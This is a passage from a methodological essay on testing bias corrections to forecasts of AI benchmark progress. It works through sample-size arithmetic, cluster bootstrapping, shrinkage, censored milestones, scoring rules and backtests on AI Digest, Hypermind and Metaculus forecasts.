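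In 2024, Metaculus proposed a similar correction for a tournament between forecasting bots, giving each of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions count as 1.5 in total, and five as 2.2, close to the 2.3 in the table. Metaculus admits such weights are subjective, but argues they are better than the most common practice, which is to treat related questions as independent. The weights changed its rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because its three bad misses on geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions.

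A single round isn't enough to estimate the correlation. If an unexpected breakthrough makes every forecast in a round too low by the same amount, the errors look exactly like those of a panel that always underestimates progress, and only data from other rounds can show whether the error persists.

Having many respondents doesn't solve the problem either. AI Digest received 1,428 answers to its four questions about benchmarks scored in per cent, but these answers concern only four outcomes. More respondents make the median less noisy, but they don't add information about whether AI progress tends to exceed it.

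### What four benchmarks can show

The four benchmarks show that one survey can prove little. Their log-odds errors were −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath. The average is +0.27, which would suggest a small upward correction. The figures below are simple arithmetic on these errors, not Epoch AI's calculations.

The errors' standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 0.68. Dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 0.34, which is larger than the average. With so few values, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.81 to +1.35. A correction at the lower end would turn a forecast of 40% into 23%, and one at the upper end would turn it into 72%. The average also depends heavily on which benchmarks the survey included. It would be +0.02 without Cybench and +0.54 without SWE-bench Verified.

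Even the standard error of 0.34 is too small if the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, it becomes about 0.56. Correlated errors cancel out less when averaged, and their spread doesn't include the part they share, because that part moves all four together.

How many questions would be enough? The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a bias that really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent questions needed is about:

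7.85 × (standard deviation / bias)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a bias of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.68 therefore takes about 50 questions. If the questions come in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the number needed rises to about 110.

At five benchmarks a year, collecting 110 questions would take 22 years. Asking more questions each year would help only a little. At this correlation, a year's questions can't be worth more than 3.3 independent ones, so it would still take at least 15 years. Monthly surveys don't avoid this limit if most of their questions are about the end of the same year, because the same model releases affect all the answers.

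These numbers are rough because the spread comes from only four errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.39 to 2.5, so the number of independent questions needed could be from 16 to 700. The size of the bias matters just as much. A bias of 0.54 would take about 13 independent questions to detect, a quarter as many as a bias of 0.27.

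If the true bias is 0.27, a significance test on four independent questions has only about a one in eight chance of detecting it, even if the analyst knows the standard deviation. An estimate would have to be at least 0.67 to pass, about two and a half times the true bias. Publishing only significant corrections would therefore tend to make them much too large.

Showing that a correction improves new forecasts takes even more questions. A correction of 0.27 helps only if the new errors average more than half of that, so the test has to distinguish an average error of 0.27 from 0.135 rather than from zero. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, to about 200 independent questions, or 440 in clusters of five.

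Comparing two sets of forecasts on the same questions normally makes the comparison more precise. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that its comparisons between AI models are much more precise than the models' separate scores suggest, because the models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. The gain in precision is smaller when testing a shift, because a shift helps most on the questions where the original forecast was furthest below the outcome and does harm where the forecast was too high. The estimate of 200 already accounts for this.

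*ForecastBench* also treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this could overstate confidence in the differences between models. According to the paper, the variety of its questions somewhat reduces this concern, but a backtest that uses only AI questions lacks that variety.

### Resampling whole clusters

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The analyst draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They calculate the new set's average error, then repeat the whole process thousands of times to see how much the averages vary.

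When questions are related, the analyst should resample whole clusters. If a backtest covers eight survey rounds with five benchmarks each, every new sample should consist of eight rounds drawn at random, with all five benchmarks from each. Drawing 40 separate benchmarks would mix questions from different rounds and hide that the forecasts in some rounds were too low on all five benchmarks.

The cluster bootstrap fails when there are few clusters. AI Digest's four benchmarks form a single cluster, so every resample contains the same four errors and averages +0.27, and the estimated uncertainty is zero. With three rounds as the clusters and no real bias, all three averages still have the same sign one time in four. Every resample's average then has that sign too, so the bootstrap interval excludes zero even though there is no bias.

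Ignoring the clusters doesn't fix this. Drawing the four benchmarks separately gives an average of zero or below in 18% of the possible samples. A t-test, which allows for the small number of questions, gives a 24% probability of an average at least this high if there is no bias. The bootstrap percentage is lower because the bootstrap excludes the possibility of errors larger than those observed.

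Metaculus found the same problem when it compared bots with professional forecasters. One bot's questions were equivalent to only five independent ones. The bootstrap gave a 95% interval of −4 to 10 for its average score, while a t-test gave −115 to 130. Metaculus concluded that bootstrapping is unreliable with fewer than about ten scores and chose a weighted t-test as its standard method.

A simple alternative for a correction rule is to calculate one average error per round and run a t-test on those averages. With few rounds, the test requires very strong evidence. The mean of those averages has to be more than 12.7 standard errors from zero with two rounds, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

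The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster. The nine early milestones in AI Impacts' 2022 survey amount to one or two independent surprises rather than nine, because eight of them either predated the survey or came with ChatGPT. Alexander dates the ninth, writing a high school history essay, to 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release.

### Shrinking an uncertain correction

The choice isn't only between applying the full correction and ignoring it. Shrinkage reduces the estimated correction in proportion to its uncertainty:

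shrunk correction = estimate × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error, and τ is the typical size of a real bias, judged before looking at the estimate. The formula assumes that real biases follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. When the estimate is very precise, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. A very uncertain estimate gives a fraction close to 0, which leaves the forecasts almost as they were.

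If τ is 0.3 for the four benchmarks, a standard error of 0.34 makes the fraction 0.44 and reduces the correction from 0.27 to 0.12. A forecast of 40% then becomes 43% instead of 47%. With the standard error of 0.56 that allows for correlation, the correction is 0.06 and the forecast becomes 41%.

A smaller correction is also less likely to do harm. The shrunk shift of 0.12 helps whenever the average error on later forecasts is above 0.06, whereas the full shift helps only when it is above 0.135. If the full bias persists, though, the smaller shift helps less.

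Shrinkage can also fix absurd corrections, such as the infinite shift that best fits the three questions about OpenAI's risk levels. The analyst can instead choose the shift that best balances the fit to the three answers against the assumption that large biases are rare. If τ is 1, the shift is 0.89, which would turn a 30% forecast into 51%. If τ is 0.3, the shift is 0.12 and the forecast becomes 33%. Both shifts are sensible, but the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of τ.

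Ideally, the analyst would estimate τ from many earlier rounds by calculating how much their average errors vary and subtracting the variation that sampling error alone would produce. With only three or four rounds, the remainder is very unreliable and may be negative, in which case analysts usually set τ to zero and make no correction. It is safer to choose τ in advance and report the results for several values.

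### Questions that haven't resolved yet

Everything so far depends on the resolved questions being typical of all the questions people forecast. Resolved date questions usually aren't, because questions about the events that happen soonest resolve first.

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 AI milestones a median waiting time of 10 years. Suppose also that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening in the next month however long the wait has been. After 5 years, the share of milestones that have happened is 1 − 2^(−5/10), or 29%. Those milestones took an average of 2.4 years.

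An analyst who looks only at these 29 milestones sees forecasts of 10 years and an average wait of 2.4 years. The obvious rule is to cut every forecast by about three quarters, even though the forecasters made no mistake. Adding more milestones wouldn't reduce the rule's error.

Including the other 71 milestones removes the false bias. Statisticians call these observations censored, because we know only that each milestone takes at least 5 years. For exponential waiting times, the estimated rate is the number of milestones reached divided by the total time spent waiting for all of them, reached or not. The 29 reached milestones took about 68 years in total, and the other 71 have so far taken 71 × 5 = 355 years. The rate is therefore 29/423, or 0.069 per year, which corresponds to a median of ln(2)/0.069, or about 10 years.

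Real forecasts don't have to follow an exponential distribution. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher gave 13 of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of happening within five years and a 50% chance within ten. An exponential distribution with a median of ten years would give 29% within five, so it is better to use the forecasters' own probabilities. For each milestone that has happened, the analyst uses the probability they gave to the date it happened, and for each of the others, the probability they gave to it not happening by now. The best pace factor is the one that makes the whole set of results most likely.

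A simpler method is to choose one date and compare the number of milestones reached with the number expected. Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey this way and counted ten milestones reached, compared with about nine expected. It was about 90% confident that the true number reached was between 7 and 15.

The ten milestones alone would have given a very different answer. The researchers' median forecasts for them average 7.8 years, while in Alexander's table they occur an average of 5.4 years after the survey. A rule based on those ten would divide waiting times by 1.4, a 30% cut. When Rethink Priorities tried dividing them by 1.5, a similar cut, the forecasts for all 32 milestones became less accurate.

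Removing every question that resolved early causes the opposite problem. Metaculus left such questions out of its bot leaderboard, which was meant to compare forecasters, not measure their bias. In a bias estimate, leaving them out would discard milestones that AI reached quickly and keep those it did not reach by the deadline, so forecasters would seem to expect too much progress.

Some questions can only resolve early as "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so any earlier answer had to be "no". In AI, a question about whether a record will stand until 2030 would work the same way, because fast progress could break the record and produce an early "no".

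### Which questions get asked

Even a complete set of resolved questions reflects its writers' choices. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them. Those benchmarks have the most room for improvement, and AI companies may work hardest on them. A correction learned from those benchmarks might not work for a neglected benchmark or one that models have nearly mastered.

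Question sets can also differ between groups of forecasters. According to *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap*, the questions Metaculus gave its professional forecasters were a little harder and more uncertain than those it gave only to bots. If the professionals had larger errors on their questions than the bots had on theirs, the harder, more uncertain questions might be the reason.

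Questions that people or language models write from old news reports also tend to resolve "yes" more often than questions people would have asked beforehand, because news coverage favours events that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set, because the questions contained clues. They also estimate that over 90% of the set was too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as a question about a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. An analyst who enlarges a small sample of AI questions by writing more from past AI news could easily make forecasts look too low when they aren't, because the news reports breakthroughs more often than their absence.

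### Ceilings and small tests

A benchmark stops measuring progress well once models approach its highest achievable score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the top models' scores are so close that the benchmark barely separates them. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the study found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two years old. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but when the study considered several factors together, age and the number of test problems were the two most consistently linked to saturation.

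When a benchmark is nearly saturated, the score can fall much further below a high forecast than it can rise above it. AI Digest's respondents forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the score reached 80.9%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. If the practical limit was about 90%, the score could have beaten the forecast by only about two points but could have fallen short by far more. A panel that always underestimates AI's abilities can therefore look unbiased, or even too optimistic, on such a benchmark. But Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain why the score stopped where it did, so the respondents may have expected too much.

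Outcomes on small benchmarks are noisy. Cybench has 40 tasks, so its final score of 82% corresponds to about 33 solved tasks. If three fewer had been solved, the score would have been 75% and the error would have fallen from +1.03 to +0.61. The average error on the four benchmarks would then have been +0.16 instead of +0.27, so those three tasks account for about two fifths of the correction.

### Withdrawn questions and revised results

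Some questions never resolve, such as AI Digest's question about persuasion, a risk category that OpenAI withdrew. The median forecast was a 40% chance that the risk level would rise. The other three risk questions have an average signed error of +0.48. Including persuasion would have made the average +0.51 if it had resolved "yes" and +0.26 if it had resolved "no".

Dropping a withdrawn question is harmless only if the withdrawal is unrelated to the likely answer. This is hard to check when the company that decides the answer also decides whether to keep measuring. It is therefore best to report the average under both possible answers, as above, and check whether both averages still support the correction.

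Such cases are fairly common. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. A human expert checked 100 questions written by their own system and found three that needed annulling because the data were unavailable, in one case due to a US government shutdown.

Incorrectly resolved questions are another source of error. The same check found two questions that the automated system had resolved the wrong way, one in each direction, and two that it should have annulled. Even random mistakes can create a small bias, because about 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "no", so more "no" answers than "yes" answers would be reversed. If 5% of answers were reversed at random, the share of "yes" would rise from 30% to 32%, and perfectly calibrated forecasts would seem two points too low.

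Results can also be incomplete. The survey's final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. The best recorded score can come only from a model that someone tested, so a missing test can make progress look slower than it was, but never faster.

OSWorld's developers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, so respondents had forecast the score on a somewhat different test. Epoch AI later revised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. This revision increased the error from +0.27 to +0.57 in log-odds and reduced the number of independent questions needed to detect the average bias from about 90 to about 50.

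## What counts as an improvement?

A correction improves a set of forecasts if the corrected versions are more accurate on held-out questions. But different accuracy measures can rank the original and corrected forecasts differently, and when there are few questions, the outcome of a single question can change which set looks better.

### Scoring rules

Squared error suits forecasts that are single numbers. Probabilities need a proper scoring rule, a measure on which forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they believe. The distance between a probability and the outcome isn't proper. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a distance of 0.42 if they say 30% and 0.30 if they say 0%. A correction rule that rounded every low probability down to zero would therefore seem to improve the forecasts.

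*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives formulas for three proper scoring rules. In the table, *p* is the forecast probability, *y* is the outcome and lower scores are better.

| Score | Formula | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (p − y)², where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" | Yes-or-no questions |
| Log score | −ln(probability given to what happened) | Yes-or-no questions, especially about unlikely events |
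| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | Numbers and dates |

In the CRPS, F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most *x*, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the answer was at most *x* and 0 if not. The formula treats every possible value of *x* as a yes-or-no question and adds up the Brier scores. Suppose a panel's median forecast for a benchmark score is 40%, its 90th percentile is 63%, and the actual score is 55%. The panel gave a 50% chance that the score would be at most 40%. It was higher, so the squared error at 40% is 0.25. The panel also gave a 90% chance that the score would be at most 63%, which it was, so the squared error at 63% is 0.01.

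The log score also works for numerical questions if it uses the forecast's probability density at the true answer. It depends only on the density at that point, whereas the CRPS uses the whole distribution and gives credit for a near miss. The log score also has no upper limit, so it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Metaculus' AI questions show how much the type of question can matter too. Besides its community median, the platform calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the result towards the extremes to compensate for human biases. Metaculus scored both in its 2023 review:

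| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no | CRPS, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The adjusted forecast was better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the others. On numerical questions, the community median's advantage was clearer under the log score than under the CRPS. One analyst explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical forecasts, and that pushing those further made them worse.

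### Why the average error is not enough

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average signed error, as they did in Open Philanthropy's tournament. A correction can therefore bring that average to zero while barely improving accuracy.

For the four benchmarks scored in per cent in AI Digest's survey, adding the average log-odds error of 0.27 to each forecast brings the average error to zero but reduces the mean squared error only from 0.42 to 0.35, or by 17%. The remaining error comes from differences between the benchmarks, which no single shift can remove.

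The same correction looks much better in percentage points, where it reduces the mean squared error by 41%, from 152 to 90. It moves the forecast for SWE-bench Verified from 88% to 90.6%, further from the result of 80.9%, and log-odds give this mistake more weight because it is near the top of the scale. These figures are calculated from the survey's results on the same questions used to choose the shift, so neither percentage is evidence that the correction works.

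### When a shift helps

The invented backtest of a 10-point correction showed that a correction in the right direction can do harm. If the true bias is *b* and a rule adds *c* to every forecast, each error *e* becomes *e* − *c*. Expanding (*e* − *c*)² and averaging over the questions shows that the mean squared error changes by:

c² − 2bc = c(c − 2b)

A shift of *c* reduces the mean squared error only when *c* lies between 0 and 2*b*, so a helpful shift must have the same sign as the bias *b* and be less than twice its size. The best shift is *b*, which reduces the error by *b*². A shift of half that size achieves three quarters of the reduction, while a shift of 3*b* increases the error by 3*b*².

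Analysts don't know *b*, so they estimate the shift from past questions. If the estimates are right on average but vary with standard error SE, applying the full estimated shift changes the mean squared error on new questions by SE² − *b*² on average. The correction therefore helps on average only if the bias is larger than the standard error. For the four benchmarks, the standard error is 0.34 even if their errors are independent. If the true bias were 0.27, applying the full shift estimated from them would increase the mean squared error by about 0.04 on average.

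The condition applies to squared error on the scale where the shift is added. It doesn't apply exactly when a log-odds shift is evaluated with the Brier or log score, because the same shift changes different probabilities by different amounts.

### How one question can decide a backtest

Adding 1 to the log-odds of the superforecasters' olympiad forecast raises it from 2.3% to 6.0%. This correction improves the log score by ln(0.060/0.023) = 0.96 if the event happens and worsens it by ln(0.977/0.940) = 0.039 if it doesn't. The gain from one such event happening therefore offsets the losses from about 25 that don't happen.

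Suppose a backtest has 20 independent questions, each with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 2.3%. The correction is harmful here, because it helps only if such events happen more than 3.9% of the time. But there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 events happens, and one is enough to make the correction look good. It would gain 0.96 on that question and lose 0.039 on each of the other 19, for a net gain of 0.22. If none of the events happened, the correction would lose 0.78.

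When a backtest includes both unlikely events and questions near 50%, the unlikely events can dominate the log score and the questions near 50% can dominate the Brier score. Under the Brier score, the olympiad hit still offsets about 23 misses, nearly the same ratio as under the log score, but it gains only 0.07, compared with 0.18 for a hit on a question where the forecast was 50%. Under the log score, those hits gain 0.96 and 0.38.

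According to Metaculus (2026), 38% of the winners in its autumn 2025 tournament set a minimum and maximum for their bots' probabilities, and the more successful winners did so more often. Metaculus suggests that one very confident mistake can cancel a season of gains.

### What the rule has to beat

A corrected forecast must at least be more accurate than the original. It must also be more accurate than forecasts from simpler methods, since a rule that turns a terrible forecast into a poor one isn't useful if extending a trend line would do better.

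The no-change and trend algorithms were hard to beat in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but found only weak evidence that it was more accurate than the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it was more accurate than the trend algorithm. A correction could have improved the median and still left it less accurate than the trend algorithm.

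These results cover all the tournament's resolved subjects, but a no-change forecast is much easier to beat on AI benchmarks. If AI Digest's respondents had repeated the best scores after OpenAI announced o3, their mean squared error on the four benchmarks would have been about 1,200 squared percentage points, compared with 152 for their actual medians. Beating a no-change forecast there would be little evidence that a correction helps. How hard a baseline is to beat can also depend on how far ahead people forecast. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) found that no team forecasting US COVID-19 deaths beat a simple statistical baseline one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks.

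A less obvious baseline is a wider distribution with the same centre. If the result is far above the forecast, an upward shift and a widening rule will both appear to help, although only the shift assumes that forecasters underestimate progress. The interval score can compare the two rules using only the ends of an 80% range. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend it because it accounts for both width and coverage. The score, where lower is better, is the width of the range plus, if the result falls outside it, ten times the distance to the nearest end.

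| Forecast | 80% range | Score if the result is 13% | Score if it is 50% | Score if it is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% to 63% | 122 | 42 | 162 |
| Shifted by 0.27 in log-odds | 26% to 69% | 173 | 43 | 103 |
| Widened by a factor of 1.5 | 14% to 73% | 69 | 59 | 79 |

If the result is 75%, the shift improves the original score, but widening improves it more. An analyst who compared the shift only with the original would take this as evidence of underestimation, when the range might just have been too narrow. Repeated results on the high side would favour the shift, while results on both sides would favour widening.

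Another group's forecast can also make a correction unnecessary. On the four prominent AI results from the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probabilities would have to rise by between 1.0 and 1.5 in log-odds to match the domain experts'. Any smaller correction would have been less accurate than using the experts' forecasts. But nobody could have known this from the groups' overall accuracy, because they scored almost the same across the 38 resolved questions.

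A skill score expresses the gain over a baseline as a fraction of the largest possible gain. For the Brier score and CRPS, where a perfect score is 0, it is:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

On Metaculus' yes-or-no AI questions, the community median has a Brier skill score of 17% and the Metaculus Prediction 27%, measured against a constant forecast of 50%. That baseline is weak because about 70% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve "no". If the same were true of the AI questions, a constant forecast of 30% would have had a Brier score of 0.21, almost as good as the community median's 0.207. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the problem becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

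### Testing the difference

Gneiting and Raftery explain that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same set of questions. Otherwise, a forecaster can look skilled just by answering easier questions. On a question with a true probability of 40%, for example, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A backtest can avoid this by comparing the original and corrected forecasts question by question. The analyst subtracts the corrected forecast's score from the original's, so a positive difference means the correction helped. In the invented backtest that added 10 points to the forecasts for benchmarks D, E and F, the squared errors were 196, 25 and 0 before the correction and 16, 225 and 100 after. The differences are +180, −200 and −100, which average −40.

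The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether such an average could easily be due to chance. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, meaning that it divides the average by a standard error that allows for related errors. With *n* differences in order of time, the statistic is:

DM = average difference / √(V/n)

V is the variance of the differences plus twice the sum of the covariances between differences whose forecast periods overlap. If forecasts look *h* periods ahead, the sum includes pairs of differences up to *h* − 1 periods apart.

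In small samples, the original test finds differences too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by:

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

The analyst then compares the corrected statistic with Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which requires stronger evidence when *n* is small. If the forecasts look one period ahead, the corrected test is the same as an ordinary paired t-test. For D, E and F, treated as independent, the test correction changes the statistic from −0.43 to −0.35, and the p-value is 0.76. The bias correction made the score worse on these three questions, but they are too few to show that it usually would.

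Forecasts that look several periods ahead are harder to test. With eight yearly rounds of two-year forecasts, the small-sample correction reduces the statistic by 19%. The estimate of V can also be negative, which makes the square root impossible to compute. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) found that this happens frequently in small samples.

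The formula also assumes one difference per date, so an analyst has to first average the differences within each survey round, which leaves very few numbers. Hansen and Timmermann remark that the test would have had limited success if it had worked only for human forecasts, such as those in surveys, because there are so few such forecasts.

Even a fairly large set of paired questions may not settle a comparison. In Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the median of ten professional forecasters beat the median of nine top bots on 113 shared questions (p = 0.036). The bots' average score was 11.3 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 21.8 points lower). A small correction to a panel's median usually changes forecasts by less than the gap between two separate teams, so its effect may be harder to detect.

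A more basic objection is that holding questions back wastes scarce data. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, a retrospective on the Diebold-Mariano test, argues that the test was meant for comparing forecasts and that researchers misuse it to compare models in simulated out-of-sample tests. It says simpler and more convincing comparisons are possible with the full sample. The criticism is fair if the bias stays the same over time. But a full-sample comparison can't show whether a bias from 2022 still exists in 2025, which is the main thing anyone using a correction needs to know.

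### Leaving out each cluster

To check whether the result depends on one surprise, which a p-value doesn't show, the analyst can leave out each cluster of related questions in turn and recalculate the average improvement. In the example with 20 unlikely events and one hit, leaving out the hit turns a gain of 0.22 into a loss of 0.74. If a correction helps only when the questions affected by ChatGPT are included, the backtest shows only that the correction suited one event.

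A stricter version also refits the rule each time. For AI Digest's four benchmarks, this means estimating the shift from three and applying it to the fourth:

| Benchmark left out | Shift from the other three | Original error | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +0.54 | −0.55 | −1.09 |
| Cybench | +0.02 | +1.03 | +1.01 |
| OSWorld | +0.17 | +0.57 | +0.40 |
| FrontierMath | +0.35 | +0.03 | −0.32 |

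The mean squared error rises from 0.42 to 0.62, although it fell to 0.35 when the shift was chosen using all four benchmarks. The correction slightly reduces the error on Cybench and OSWorld but increases it more on the other two.

This is not a proper backtest, because all four forecasts came from the same survey and resolved at the same time. The benchmarks probably also share some errors, which would normally make a shift learned from three of them look better on the fourth than it would in a new year, but the shift still failed.

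### A correction tested on many questions

Corrections are easier to test on forecasting bots, which answer hundreds of questions on varied subjects. Metaculus applied Platt scaling, which adjusts the slope and intercept of the log-odds, to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, with a p-value of 0.00052, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The larger gain is similar to a year's improvement by leading language models on ForecastBench, which Metaculus says was estimated in October 2025 at 0.016 on a difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

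Metaculus doesn't say in its summary whether it measured the gain on held-out questions. If it fitted and scored the scaling on the same forecasts, the p-value overstates the evidence.

A rough calculation suggests that this would matter less here than in an AI survey. Fitting two useless parameters will, by chance, reduce the average squared error by about 2*v*/*n*, where *v* is the typical squared error and *n* is the number of independent questions. If *v* is 0.2, the false gain is about 0.001 with 400 questions, far below the gain of 0.016 that Metaculus reported. With the ten resolved questions in AI Digest's survey, it would be about 0.04, more than twice the reported gain.

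The result shows that recalibration can work, but the bots' errors may have little in common with a panel's errors about AI progress. Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* that extremizing can worsen calibration when forecasters share a biased starting point.

### When a better score changes a decision

A correction has practical value only if it leads someone to act differently. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to prepare for a new AI capability, and preparing would prevent a $10 million loss if the capability arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of arrival is above 10%. Raising the forecast from 2.3% to 6.0% would not change the company's decision, however much it improves the score.

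If preparing costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, the threshold for preparing is 5%, so correcting the forecast from 2.3% to 6.0% leads the company to prepare. This could still be the wrong decision. If such capabilities arrive 4.5% of the time, the corrected forecast has better expected Brier and log scores than the original, but it is above the threshold while the true rate is below it. Preparing would then save $0.9 million on average, less than it costs.

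This can happen because the Brier score gives equal weight to every possible threshold from 0 to 100%, while the company cares about only one. If the analyst knows that threshold in advance, they can also calculate what the original and corrected forecasts would have cost the company on the held-out questions. This requires even more data than comparing scores, because the costs differ only on questions where the correction moves the forecast across the threshold. A backtest of a few dozen questions might include only one or two of these.

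## What happens when a rule learned from one round is applied to the next?

Nobody appears to have published a test that takes a correction learned from one round of AI capability forecasts and applies it to the next. The nearest evidence comes from contests and surveys held between 2021 and 2026. In several of them, a correction based on one large miss would have made later forecasts worse, partly because forecasters had already reacted to the miss.

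Work on related problems doesn't fill the gap. The bot that Phan and colleagues recalibrated, one of several that *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews, answered general questions rather than questions about AI capabilities. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a plateau is a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, but it compares its models on the data used to fit them. In its limitations section, the paper describes this as inevitable with so little data and calls for more rigorous ways to judge such forecasts.

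The calculations below are therefore new, based on published forecasts and results, except where a source is cited. Errors are in log-odds unless stated otherwise.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in a year later:

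| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The average error over the four benchmarks was +0.58, and MATH accounted for most of it.

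The MATH error depended on a single day. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. (Steinhardt, in a later review, dates the result to July.) Before Minerva, the best score was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the error would have been about −0.66 instead of +1.94. The average over the four benchmarks would then have been −0.07, and an analyst would have concluded that the forecasters had no bias worth correcting.

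### The same platform a year later

The contest allows something close to a real backtest, because Hypermind's forecasters could update their predictions for June 2023 after seeing the 2022 results. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, which Steinhardt wrote in July 2022, gives their medians at that point as 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. Hypermind again underestimated both benchmarks, MMLU badly. The results were 69.6% and 86.4%, so the errors were +0.25 and +0.88.

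The table shows how several corrections would have changed those two forecasts and the forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in per cent in AI Digest's survey for 2025. The last two columns give the mean squared error, which happens to be 0.42 for both sets without a correction.

| Errors used to set the shift | Shift | Hypermind, June 2023 | AI Digest, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
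| MATH 2022 | +1.94 | 1.99 | 3.14 |
| MATH and MMLU 2022 | +1.19 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| All four benchmarks 2022 | +0.58 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| MATH and MMLU, 2022 and 2023 | +0.88 | Not a fair test | 0.72 |

Correcting Hypermind's 2023 forecasts with the average of all four 2022 errors would have removed about three quarters of the squared error. It would have changed 64.1% to 76%, which is a little too high, and 72.5% to 82%, which is a little too low. But this improvement depends on including two vision benchmarks in the average. Someone correcting the MATH and MMLU forecasts in July 2022 might reasonably have used only the errors on those two benchmarks, which would have made the forecasts slightly worse.

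Correcting each benchmark by its own past error doesn't solve the problem either. It would have improved the MMLU forecast by raising it from 72.5% to 80%, but it would also have raised the MATH forecast from 64.1% to 93%. The mean squared error would have been 1.52.

A pace factor fails on MATH for a similar reason. The best score was 6.9% when people made their first forecasts. They expected it to rise by 0.67 in log-odds by June 2022, but it rose by 2.61, 3.9 times as much. Multiplying the gain they expected over the following year by 3.9 gives a forecast of 90% for June 2023, again far above the actual result of 69.6%.

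Steinhardt expected progress on MATH to slow because he had found that scores on other benchmarks often rise enormously at first and then more slowly. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021, and at that rate they would have reached 85.1% by June 2023. He guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave a forecast of 71%. A correction learned from a benchmark's first big jump is likely to be too large afterwards.

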